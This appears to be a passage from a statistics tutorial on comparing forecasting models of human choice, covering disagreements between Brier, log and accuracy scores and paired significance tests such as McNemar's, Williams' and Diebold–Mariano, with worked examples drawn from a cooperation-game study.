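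The conflict between squared error and log loss is especially clear for rare events. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) discusses an example in which the true probability is 0.10 and two models forecast 0 and 0.25. The forecast of 0 has the better expected Brier score, 0.1000 against 0.1125, although it rules out an event that happens one time in ten. Acting on the forecast of 0 leads to the wrong decision at thresholds below 0.10, while acting on 0.25 does so at thresholds between 0.10 and 0.25. The second range is wider, so the forecast of 0.25 scores worse when all thresholds count equally. Log loss gives so much weight to thresholds near 0 that the forecast of 0 has an infinite expected loss.

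Scores can also disagree on real forecasts. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013) ranked ten people who had each forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events. The rankings by Brier score and by log score correlated at only 0.15. The person who came third on the Brier score came last on the log score, after making some extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Ten people and 21 events are too few to show how often rankings diverge this much, and Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that earlier researchers usually found close agreement. But the case shows that using a strictly proper score doesn't settle which forecaster is best, since the Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

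### When some thresholds never arise

A decision-maker often knows that some thresholds are irrelevant. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, made this the basis of an objection to the Brier score. They imagine a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20 per cent of patients. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but missing the spread leads to a recurrence. Two tests are available, with these results per 1,000 patients:

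| | Needless operations | Missed patients | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 400 | 10 | 410 |
| Specific test | 40 | 100 | 140 |

If a test result counts as a forecast of 0 or 1, the Brier score is the error rate, which is 0.41 for the sensitive test and 0.14 for the specific one. The specific test therefore scores better, even though it misses ten times as many patients. Replacing 0 and 1 with the actual probability of disease after each result narrows the gap to 0.139 against 0.117, but the specific test still has the better score.

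Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit* instead, which is the share of patients correctly treated minus c/(1 − c) times the share needlessly treated. At a threshold of c = 5 per cent, a missed patient counts as much as 19 needless operations. Net benefit is then 0.169 for the sensitive test and 0.098 for the specific one, a ranking that matches clinical judgement.

Net benefit has its own drawback, since it requires a single threshold and doctors may disagree about where to put it. Flores and colleagues reply that the fault lies in averaging over irrelevant thresholds, not in averaging itself. They keep the integral but run it only from the lowest plausible threshold, a, to the highest, b. With equal weights, the calculation for one choice is:

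1. If the forecast p is outside the range, move it to the nearest end, and call the result p′.
2. Do the same with the outcome y to get y′.
3. Calculate (y − p′)² − (y − y′)², and divide by b − a.

The result is twice the average loss over the range. For thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent, the average loss is 0.125 for a needless operation and 0.875 for a missed patient. The sensitive test therefore has an average loss of 0.40 × 0.125 + 0.01 × 0.875 = 0.059 per patient, compared with 0.093 for the specific test, so the limited score favours the sensitive test, as net benefit does.

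Flores and colleagues recreated the original comparison with a million simulated patients, and their figures for the two tests match this calculation. Some of their other rows look doubtful. In them, a well-calibrated model has an ordinary Brier score of 0.17 and a version that understates risk has 0.15. Lower scores are better, so understating risk should have raised the score. Their printed formula for the Brier score also omits a factor of 2 that appears in its proof, and their formula for log loss has the wrong sign, which would reverse the ranking if someone copied it into a program.

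A test on real data compared two models for deciding which women should be prescribed a drug to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the drug when a woman's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, but sources put that threshold anywhere from 1.66 to 3 per cent. A model trained with a 2 per cent threshold in mind had a worse ordinary Brier score than a standard version of the same model (0.0415 against 0.0263), but a better score when only thresholds in the disputed range were counted (0.000545 against 0.000662). The specialised model is therefore better for prescribing this drug, but poor for almost any other use. Scores limited to a range are proper but not strictly proper, because they ignore errors when the forecast and the true probability are both above the range or both below it.

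The same idea explains what clipping extreme forecasts does. Log loss computed after clipping forecasts to between ε and 1 − ε ranks models exactly as log loss limited to thresholds in that range does, because the two differ by a constant. A limit of 0.01 therefore ignores decisions in which one error is more than 99 times as bad as the other. Lowering the limit to 0.001, which puts Model B ahead of Model D, includes ratios up to 999. An evaluator who can say which ratios matter can use them to choose between the limits.

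A smooth weight can replace a hard range. Merkle and Steyvers use the family

$$w(c)=c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1},$$

which gives log loss when α and β are both 0 and, apart from a constant factor, the Brier score when both are 1. As both grow together, the weight concentrates at 0.5 and the ranking approaches that of accuracy. Unequal values move the centre. With α = 9 and β = 3, the weight centres on 0.75, and the person who came sixth on the Brier score came first. Flores and colleagues favour a range because experts can more easily name the lowest and highest plausible thresholds than say how fast the weight should fall away from the middle.

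### Two disagreements in the cooperation study

Nay and Vorobeychik report the same accuracy for fEWA, the learning model from game theory, and for the constant baseline, but different log-likelihoods:

| | fEWA | Baseline | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first period | 48% | 48% | 68% |
| Log-likelihood, first period | −748 | −761 | −656 |
| Accuracy, later periods | 62% | 62% | 86% |
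| Log-likelihood, later periods | −3,108 | −3,146 | −1,624 |

The simplest explanation is that both models predicted defection for nearly every choice. If so, fEWA could lower its predicted probability of cooperation from 0.48 to 0.35 for players who were more likely to defect. This would improve its log-likelihood but not its accuracy, because any probability below 0.5 counts as a prediction of defection.

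But the improvement is small. In later periods, fEWA's log-likelihood lead of 38 points per game is 0.008 per choice, or 2.5 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the full model. In the first period the share is 12 per cent, but the gap is much smaller. The log-likelihood shows that fEWA's forecasts contain some information, but the tie on accuracy fairly reflects how little they would help someone predict the next move.

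The second disagreement is between the full model and the static-only model, which knows the rules of the game but ignores what the players do:

| Score | Setting | Full model | Static-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, later periods | Next choice | 86% | 68% |
| RMSE, by period | Whole run | 0.149 | 0.154 |
| Correlation, by period | Whole run | 0.755 | 0.709 |
| RMSE, by game | Whole run | 0.126 | 0.113 |
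| Correlation, by game | Whole run | 0.774 | 0.819 |

In whole runs, the full model leads when the scores use separate periods and falls behind only when they use one average per game. The, switch from next-choice forecasts to whole runs, in which the full model has to build on its own simulated moves, therefore does not by itself explain the reversal. Averaging removes the changes over time that the full model is designed to predict. It also hides the fact that the static-only model cannot distinguish a habitual cooperator from a habitual defector. The differences between the two models in whole runs are small enough to be due to chance, so the safest reading is that they predict average cooperation about equally well.

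The researcher could also test how much of the 18-point gap in accuracy comes from access to the players' real moves by scoring both models without that history. To do this, the researcher would use each model's simulated cooperation rate in a period as its forecast for every player in that period, then compute the log score on single choices. If the two log scores were close, the real history would account for most of the full model's advantage. If the full model still had a clear lead, it would also be better at predicting how cooperation changes over time.

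The opposite calculation, averaging the next-choice forecasts by game, is less informative. How cooperative players are in one period roughly predicts how cooperative they will be in the next, so almost any model that uses their actual moves would come close to the observed average.

### From the pattern to the cause

Some patterns of disagreement point to particular faults. The causes listed here are the likeliest ones, and each check can rule its cause out:

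| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Good accuracy, poor log-likelihood | Forecasts too close to 0 or 1 | List the choices with the largest losses, and compare forecasts with observed rates |
| Same accuracy, different log-likelihood | Same calls with different confidence | Divide the gap by the number of choices, and compare it with the distance to a good model |
| Good correlation, poor RMSE | Forecasts too high or too low throughout, or on the wrong scale | Compare the means, and regress observed on predicted rates |
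| Good next-choice scores, poor whole runs | Model copies the last choice, or an early error carries forward | Compare with a forecast that repeats the last choice, then restart the runs from the real first choices |
| RMSE and log-likelihood in conflict | A few near-certain forecasts that failed, or errors that cancel in the averages | Compute the Brier score on the same single choices |

The last check separates two problems. If the Brier score ranks the models the same way as RMSE on averages, as it does for Models B and D, the conflict comes from how the scores treat extreme forecasts, and a Murphy diagram will show which thresholds are responsible. If the Brier score ranks them the same way as the log-likelihood instead, the averages are probably hiding errors about individual people, and the researcher should check whether the model gives higher forecasts to the people who are more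 likely to take option 1.

Nay and Vorobeychik's dynamic-only model is a real example of the first pattern. On opening moves, it was more accurate than the baseline (57 per cent to 48), but its log-likelihood was worse because it made overconfident predictions based on invented earlier moves.

Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Suppose we replace Model C's forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.75 and 0.40, the rates observed when it made those forecasts. Its predicted choices and accuracy stay the same, but its log score rises from −1.331 to −0.590, close to Model B's −0.573. Nearly all of the gap between the two models' log scores therefore came from Model C's overconfidence. The improvement would probably be somewhat smaller if the replacement values were estimated from training data.

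Scores can also disagree when the model is sound, because they cover different choices or weight them differently. Accuracy may give each game equal weight, while a total log-likelihood gives more weight to games with many choices. One score may leave out the first period or treat missing forecasts differently. It is worth recomputing both scores on the same choices with the same weights before looking for a psychological explanation.

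### Fixing the main score in advance

A researcher who computes four scores and then decides which one matters can make any of the four constructed models the winner. Even in an honest comparison of two equally good models, the researcher's favourite would beat its rival on at least one score 15 times out of 16 if the scores were independent. Real scores are positively correlated, so the true chance is lower, but still more than one half.

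The remedy is to choose one main score before seeing any results on the held-out data. The order of decisions matters, because each one narrows the next:

1. Write down what the model is for, and whether it will have the person's real earlier choices at that point.
2. If someone will act on the forecasts at a known threshold, use the average cost at that threshold. This is equivalent to accuracy when both errors are equally bad.
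3. If the threshold is uncertain but has plausible limits, use a score limited to that range.
4. If the aim is to predict rates, use RMSE on averages, and state the groups or periods.
5. If no decision is in view, use the log score or the Brier score on single choices.
6. Record the remaining details, such as any limit on extreme forecasts, the rule for ties and the weight of each group.

Step 5 leaves a choice between the log score and the Brier score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* finds no obvious reason to favour one strictly proper score over all others. For most models of human choice, the log score with a stated error rate is a sensible default, because researchers usually fit the models by maximising the same quantity and because a theory that nearly rules out a common choice should be penalised for it. The Brier score is better when forecasts near 0 and 1 are unreliable for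 reasons unrelated to the theory, such as being estimated from a small number of simulated runs.

The forecasts, like the choice of score, need to be settled in advance. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls leading a football prediction tournament with a few games to go. To make sure he won, he replaced his probabilities with more cautious ones, which turned out to be almost the same as the second-place player's. The tournament used a proper score, but a prize for first place gives the leader a reason to protect the lead instead of reporting honest probabilities. MacKay concludes that players should submit all their forecasts in advance. A modeller can do the same by saving every model's forecasts for the held-out choices before computing any scores.

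The paper should still report the other scores as diagnostics. If one of them reveals a fault, the researcher should report it and may well want to change the model or even the main score. The revised comparison must then use choice data that did not influence the change.

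## Testing the difference between two models on the same data

Two models' scores on the same choices may differ only by chance. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The test should take the difference between the two models' scores on each choice or group (the *paired differences*) and check whether these differences average zero.

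### Why pairing works

Suppose Models X and Y have these log scores in eight groups, such as eight games with different rules:

| Group | Model X | Model Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.35 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.60 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.49 | −0.48 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.70 | −0.74 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.37 | −0.40 | 0.03 |
| 6 | −0.60 | −0.66 | 0.06 |
| 7 | −0.30 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| 8 | −0.54 | −0.57 | 0.03 |
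| Mean | −0.485 | −0.510 | 0.025 |

Some groups are much harder to predict than others, so Model Y's score ranges from −0.28 to −0.74. But the groups that are hard for one model are also hard for the other, and the differences range only from −0.02 to 0.06. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, describes such data with a simple equation. Applied to groups, the score of model m in group g is

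$$s_{m,g}=\mu+\alpha_m+\delta_g+\gamma_{m,g},$$

where μ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's advantage, $\delta_g$ is how easy the group is, and $\gamma_{m,g}$ is the remaining noise. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes μ and $\delta_g$, which leaves the difference in advantage and some noise.

The variance of the difference shows how much this helps:

$$\text{Var}(X-Y)=\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Y)-2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y).$$

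In the example, the variance of the difference is 0.01974 + 0.02551 − 2 × 0.02224 = 0.00077. An unpaired test leaves out the covariance term, so it uses a variance almost 60 times as large.

The *paired t-test* takes four steps:

1. Average the differences, which gives 0.025.
2. Calculate their standard deviation, dividing the sum of squares by 7, one less than the number of groups. This gives 0.0278.
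3. Divide by √8 to get the standard error of the average, 0.0098.
4. Divide the average by its standard error. The result is t = 2.55, and with 7 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.04.

For the unpaired test, each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15 between groups. The standard error is √(2 × 0.15²/8) = 0.075, so t is only 0.33 and p is 0.74. Weather forecasters have made the same mistake with real data, using tests that ignore the shared observations. *Comparing Forecast Skill* (DelSole and Tippett, 2014) shows that such tests are biased towards finding no difference, and DelSole warns in a set of slides that they may have missed some real improvements.

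Pairing doesn't always help this much. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of language models on whether they answered test questions correctly, and found that pairing typically cut the variance by only about half. Language models usually sample their answers at random, which adds separate noise to each model's score that subtracting the scores can't cancel. Two models that state probabilities for the same choice are scored against the same outcome, so they share most of the noise. Whole-run forecasts are an exception because each model's simulated runs involve separate random draws, though running more simulations reduces that noise.

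All the tests in this section assume that the differences are independent of one another. If they are not, a test can miss a real difference between the models or indicate one that does not exist. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) found both errors in a common test of forecasts made over time.

### Four tests on the same eight differences

The paired t-test is a test of whether the average difference is zero. It assumes that the average would be roughly normally distributed over repeated samples, which is hard to check with eight groups. Three other tests avoid this assumption:

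| Test | What it uses | p |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Which model won each group | 0.29 |
| Permutation test | The actual differences | 0.06 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Which model won, and the rank of each difference by size | 0.05 |
| Paired t-test | The actual differences, with a normal approximation | 0.04 |

The *sign test* checks whether each model is equally likely to win a group. Model X won six of the eight. If every group were a coin toss, a split of 6–2 or wider, in either direction, would occur with probability 2 × (28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 0.29. The test ignores the size of each win or loss. Model X's two losses were only 0.01 and 0.02, while its largest wins were 0.05 and 0.06.

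The *Wilcoxon test* uses some of that information. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and gives tied differences the average of their ranks. Model X's two losses have ranks 1 and 2.5, which add up to 3.5 out of a possible 36. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, 6 of the 256 possible patterns of signs would give Model X's losses a total of 3.5 or less. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in Model Y's favour gives p = 12/256 = 0.047.

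The *permutation test* applies the same procedure to the differences themselves. Model X's losses add up to 0.03, and 8 of the 256 patterns would give a total that small. Doubling again gives p = 16/256 = 0.063. The Wilcoxon and permutation tests fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold, but with eight groups every p-value is a multiple of 2/256, so their p-values are only two steps apart. Both tests give moderate evidence for Model X.

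The sign test can favour the model with the worse average. If a model gains 0.01 in nine groups and loses 0.20 in the tenth, the sign test gives p = 0.02 in its favour, although its average difference is −0.011. A researcher who wants to know which model usually does better should use the sign test. The paired t-test or the permutation test is better for the size of the average gain. The researcher should choose the test before seeing the differences, because trying four tests gives four chances to get a p-value below 0.05.

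### Accuracy: McNemar's test

On a single choice, two models' accuracies differ only when one model is right and the other is wrong. *McNemar's test* uses just these choices. Suppose two models make calls on 400 choices:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 240 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 25 | 95 |

The first model has an accuracy of 70 per cent and the second 66.25 per cent. If b is the number of choices on which only the first model is right and c is the number on which only the second is, the test statistic is

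$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(40-25)^2}{40+25}=3.46,$$

and with one degree of freedom, p is about 0.06. An unpaired comparison of the two accuracies would give p = 0.25.

McNemar's test is a sign test on the 65 choices where the models disagree. Wang shows that the sign test's large-sample statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c), which is 1.86 here, the square root of 3.46. The chi-squared approximation needs at least 25 disagreements, according to *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017). With fewer, the researcher can calculate an exact probability by treating each disagreement as a fair coin toss. This exact test gives p = 0.08 in the example. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) describes exact McNemar tests as too conservative and uses a compromise, the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability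 of the observed split and gives p = 0.06 here.

The 335 choices on which both models were right or both were wrong don't affect the test, but they make the gap in accuracy smaller. With the same 65 disagreements among 4,000 choices, p would still be 0.06, but the gap would shrink from 3.75 percentage points to less than 0.4.

Two published accuracies are therefore not enough to run the test. If the models above had disagreed on 215 choices, with the first right on 115 and the second on 100, their accuracies could have been the same as before, but χ² would be 1.05 and p would be 0.31. Authors who want readers to compare their models should publish the number of choices that each model got right and the other got wrong, or better still, the forecasts.

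McNemar's test treats each choice as a separate observation. For a claim about new games, a paired t-test on each game's accuracy is more suitable, because it treats each game as one observation. Nay and Vorobeychik ran this test on their thirty game structures. In later periods, the full model's accuracy of 86 per cent was significantly higher than the dynamic-only model's 85 per cent (p = 0.03). They describe testing whether the full model's values were greater, which suggests a one-sided test. If so, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.06.

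### Log score and squared error

For the log score and the Brier score, the researcher can apply the paired tests directly to the differences between the two models' scores, by choice or by group. If the groups differ in size, the log score differences should be per choice, because with total log-likelihoods a few large groups can dominate the average difference and inflate its standard error.

An infinite loss makes a t-test impossible. In the constructed example, Model D's log score is minus infinity in the first period, so its average difference from any other model is infinite. The sign and Wilcoxon tests still work because they use only the direction or rank of each difference, but they would count the infinite loss as just one lost period. Limiting extreme forecasts in advance is a better solution.

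To compare two models on RMSE, the researcher should test the difference in their squared errors and take the square root only to report the result. The root of a single squared error is an absolute error, so taking roots first would compare the models' average absolute errors, and the model with the lower average absolute error may have the higher RMSE. Suppose one model misses each of four rates by 0.10, while another predicts three exactly and misses the fourth by 0.30. The second model has the lower average absolute error (0.075 against 0.10) but the higher RMSE (0.15 against 0.10).

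In the constructed example, Model D does at least as well as Model B in every period, but four periods are too few to rule out luck. Model D's RMSE on averages is 0.060, compared with 0.104 for Model B. The differences in their squared errors, by period, are 0.0200, 0.0064, 0 and 0.0025 in Model D's favour. These average 0.0072 with a standard error of 0.0045, so t = 1.62 and p is about 0.20 with 3 degrees of freedom.

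### Two correlations with the same observed rates

A correlation is calculated from a whole series, so there are no per-group correlations to subtract. A common mistake is to test each model's correlation against zero and compare the p-values, which *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls malpractice. Two correlations can both be clearly above zero and still differ from each other, or one can be significant and the other narrowly miss significance when the two are nearly equal.

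*Williams' test* compares the correlations directly. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two models' correlations with the observed rates, $r_{12}$ the correlation between the two models' predictions, and $\bar r$ the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$. With G groups,

$$t=(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(1+r_{12})}{2\frac{G-1}{G-3}K+\bar r^2(1-r_{12})^3}},\qquad K=1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12},$$

and t has G − 3 degrees of freedom. Steiger's test serves the same purpose but first transforms the correlations so that their sampling distribution is closer to normal.

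The term $r_{12}$ accounts for the pairing. Across the thirty games, the static-only model's correlation was 0.819 and the full model's was 0.774, but Nay and Vorobeychik don't report the correlation between the two sets of predictions. If it was 0.70, t would be 0.59, and if it was 0.95, t would be 1.29. The gap would be significant only if this correlation was above about 0.98.

*cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015), a free package for the programming language R, runs these tests and gives a confidence interval for the difference. For two models judged against the same data, it reports ten tests, and it is sensible to report one and say how many agree. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, which used the package to compare models of how people interpret words, does this and reports that at least eight tests agreed in every comparison.

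Williams' test assumes normally distributed data, as *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out, and choice rates near 0 or 1 often violate this. Resampling avoids the assumption:

1. Draw as many groups as there are in the data, at random and with replacement. Keep each group's observed rates together with both models' predictions.
2. Calculate both correlations on the drawn groups and subtract one from the other.
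3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences as the confidence interval.

For correlations over periods, the researcher should resample whole games, because drawing the 212 periods separately would treat neighbouring periods of one game as unrelated. Resampling is unreliable with very few groups, since many draws will then consist mostly of repeats.

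### Each score needs its own test

One model can be significantly better than another on one score and significantly worse on a different one. In the constructed example, Models A and C make different calls in the second and third periods, and Model C is right on 130 of those choices while Model A is right on 70. McNemar's test gives χ² = 18 in favour of Model C. Model A's log score is better by 0.555 per choice, with a standard error of 0.098 (t = 5.7). Both p-values are below 0.0001 if the choices are independent.

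In real data, the test results differ less dramatically between scores. For opening moves, Nay and Vorobeychik compared the full model with the static-only model and found p = 0.07 for accuracy and p = 0.31 for log-likelihood. For later periods, they compared it with the dynamic-only model, its closest competitor, and found p = 0.03 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for log-likelihood. A paper that calls a model "significantly better" should therefore name both the score and the test.

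Testing more pairs of models increases the chance of finding a significant difference where none exists. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19 per cent of the simulations, almost four times the intended 5 per cent. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It lowered the rate to about 4 per cent. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real language models on 1,497 questions, five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

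### Reporting the difference with an interval

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference is, so the report should give the average difference and a confidence interval. For the eight groups, the 95 per cent interval is

$$0.025\pm2.365\times0.0098,$$

or about 0.002 to 0.048, where 2.365 is the critical value of t with 7 degrees of freedom. Since log scores are logarithms of probabilities, Model X gave the actual choices a typical probability 2.5 per cent higher than Model Y did, and the interval runs from 0.2 to 4.9 per cent. The evidence is enough to say that Model X is probably better, but the improvement could be negligible.

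Separate error bars for the two models would hide even this. Each model's average has an interval of more than 0.1 on either side, so the two overlap almost completely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a table that lists the difference, its standard error, the interval and the correlation between the two models' scores. The correlation is useful because a reader can combine it with the separate standard errors:

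$$SE_{X-Y}=\sqrt{SE_X^2+SE_Y^2-2r\,SE_X\,SE_Y}.$$

When r is close to 1, it needs three decimal places. In the example, r is 0.991, and using 0.98 instead would raise the standard error from 0.0098 to 0.0126.

Intervals matter most when a test finds no significant difference. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two language models' answers in German when the supplied information was incomplete. McNemar's test gave p = 0.39, and the interval for the difference in accuracy extended about 25 percentage points either way. This result is not evidence that the models were equally good, because the test could have missed a very large difference.

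### How many groups are enough

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of groups needed is roughly

$$G=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2s^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,s^2}{d^2},$$

where d is the true average difference and s is the standard deviation of the differences. With the values from the worked case, this gives 7.85 × 0.0278²/0.025² = 9.7, or about ten groups. The formula uses the normal distribution, and allowing for the t distribution raises the answer to about twelve.

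Using the observed difference for d is risky because significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true effect, as Card, Henderson and colleagues warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). With eight groups and the same standard deviation, an average difference has to exceed 0.023 to be significant. If Model X's true advantage were 0.0125, every significant result in its favour would overstate it by a factor of at least 1.8. Detecting an advantage that small with 80 per cent power would require about 39 groups. It is safer to set d to the smallest difference that would matter and to estimate s from earlier data.

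For accuracy, the number of choices needed depends on how often the models disagree. Detecting the 3.75-point gap in the McNemar example would take about 900 choices if the models disagreed on 16 per cent of them, as they did there, and about 440 if they disagreed on 8 per cent. Card and colleagues estimated that a widely used 1,725-item benchmark for recognising paraphrases could reliably detect gains of 1.6 points over the best model of the time. The improvements papers claimed on it averaged 0.6 points.

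Detecting small differences between probabilities takes even more data. For squared error on single choices, MacKay shows that the difference between two forecasts' scores has a variance of 4q(1 − q)δ², where q is the true probability and δ is the gap between the forecasts. If one forecast is exactly right, its expected advantage is δ². For true probabilities near one half, putting both values into the formula for G gives about 7.85/δ² independent choices. That is 785 choices if the forecasts differ by 0.10, and 3,140 if they differ by 0.05.

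*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with betting-market prices, gives a similar figure. It reports that a one-sided test needs about 350 events to detect an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score when forecasts typically differ from the market by 0.15. A two-sided test would need about 440.

Adding choices to existing groups is easier than adding groups, but it helps only up to a point. It reduces the noise within each group but not any real variation between groups. If Model X is truly better in some games and worse in others, finding out which model is better on average requires more games.

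## Tests when choices and training data overlap

An ordinary paired test assumes that the differences between two models' scores are independent. They are related when several come from the same game, or when cross-validation fits the models to nearly the same data each time. The test then usually makes the result look more certain than it is. Both problems affect the tests in the cooperation study.

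### The published tests

Nay and Vorobeychik ran paired t-tests between their full model and its competitors:

| Score | Full model against | Differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, later periods | Dynamic-only | 30 | p = 0.03 |
| Log-likelihood, later periods | Dynamic-only | 30 | p < 0.001 |
| Accuracy, first period | Static-only | 30 | p = 0.07 |
| Log-likelihood, first period | Static-only | 30 | p = 0.31 |
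| Squared error, by period | All four | 212 | Significant against fEWA and the baseline only |
| Squared error, by game | All four | 30 | Significant against all except static-only |

These results come from the journal version. In Nay and Vorobeychik's preprint, the table note runs two sentences together, so the result below 0.001 is missing and the 0.07 seems to belong to the log-likelihood in later periods. The main text of both versions also states that the full model significantly outperforms all alternatives on log-likelihood, but this is true only for later periods.

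The journal note describes the tests as paired but "not assuming equal variances". That phrase applies only to an unpaired test, because a paired test uses a single set of numbers, the differences. The wording therefore leaves it unclear which test was used, but the p-values suggest that the scores were paired. In later periods, the two models' log-likelihoods differ by an average of 102 points per game. For an unpaired test to give p < 0.001, the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods between games would have to be below about 120 points. That is implausible, because the totals average more than 1,600 and grow with the number of choices, and some games lasted only two periods.

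### Several errors from one game

The 212 squared errors come from thirty games, about seven from each. Opening errors carry forward in whole runs, so one bad forecast can produce several large errors in a row. The differences between two models' squared errors are then correlated within a game.

As with repeated choices by one person, this correlation raises the variance of the average, by a factor called the *design effect*. With m differences per game and a correlation of ρ between any two from the same game, it is

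$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+6.07\times0.5\approx 4.0$$

for m = 7.07 and ρ = 0.5. The 212 differences then carry as much information as 212/4.0, or about 53, independent ones, and the true standard error is twice what the ordinary test uses. A correlation of 0.2 would leave about 96 effective observations, and a correlation of 1 would leave thirty. The actual correlation is unknown, but anyone with the forecasts could estimate it.

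Allowing for a positive correlation makes p-values larger, so the full model would still not differ significantly from the static-only or dynamic-only model. Its advantages over fEWA and the baseline could lose their significance. But the full model also beat both on the thirty game averages, where each game counts once, so the conclusion that it outperforms them doesn't depend on the 212 errors.

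Testing individual choices would exaggerate the evidence much more. Suppose the full and dynamic-only models disagreed on 5 per cent of the 135,772 later choices, and the full model's accuracy was one percentage point higher. McNemar's test would give a χ² of about 270 and a p-value of practically zero, compared with 0.03 for the test on thirty accuracies.

There are three common remedies, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose two models' squared errors differ as follows in four games of three periods:

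| Game | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A paired t-test on all twelve differences gives an average of 0.0125, a standard error of 0.0051 and p = 0.03.

The simplest remedy is to average within each game and test the four averages. The average difference is still 0.0125, but the standard error rises to 0.0085 and p to 0.24.

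The second remedy is a *clustered standard error*, which keeps the single differences but adds up their deviations within each game before squaring them:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{i}(d_{gi}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

Here G is the number of games, N the number of differences, $d_{gi}$ difference i in game g, and $\bar d$ the overall average. Deviations in the same direction add up in the inner sum, so the formula accounts for correlation within a game. In the example it also gives 0.0085. The two methods always agree when the games have equal numbers of periods. When the numbers of periods differ, averaging gives each game the same weight, while the clustered formula gives longer games more. In the cooperation study, the clustered formula would count a game with seven periods three and a half times as much as a game with two.

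The third remedy is to resample whole games, as for correlations. It works for any score but, like the clustered standard error, is unreliable with only a few groups.

Researchers in other fields also average before testing. Yang and colleagues' contest had 72,136 yes-or-no questions, many about the same event, and averaging within events reduced these to 1,367 scores per model. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) averages the daily differences in squared error within each month and then tests the monthly series.

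Even thirty may overstate the number of independent games in the cooperation study. The games come from eight published sources, and three of those supplied twenty games. Games from one source may share a laboratory, participant pool and style of instructions. If the differences had a correlation of 0.2 within a source, the thirty games would be worth about sixteen independent ones. The cross-validation also left out one game at a time, so the training data usually included other games from the same source. Leaving out a whole source each time would better test whether the model can predict a new experiment.

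### Errors that persist over time

When the differences form one long series, such as daily forecasts over several years, there are no separate groups to average, so economists usually use the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It extends the paired t-test by adding the correlations between nearby periods to the variance.

Let $d_1,\dots,d_T$ be the differences in loss over T periods and $\bar d$ their average. The calculation, as set out by Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, is

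$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}},\qquad \hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,\qquad \hat\gamma_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d).$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences j periods apart, and the horizon h is the number of periods ahead being forecast. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of the best possible forecasts are uncorrelated when they are at least h periods apart.

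The original test compares DM with the normal distribution, which is too lenient in short series. A correction from 1997 multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and uses the t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. For one-step-ahead forecasts, h = 1, and the corrected test is exactly the paired t-test.

For example, eight differences might be, in order, 0.04, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04, 0.01, 0.00, −0.01 and 0.00. They average 0.02, and neighbouring values are similar.

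1. The variance $\hat\gamma_0$ is 0.00045. With h = 1, the corrected statistic is 2.49 and p is 0.04.
2. The covariance of neighbours, $\hat\gamma_1$, is 0.00029. With h = 2, $\hat\omega^2$ rises to 0.00103 and DM is 1.77.
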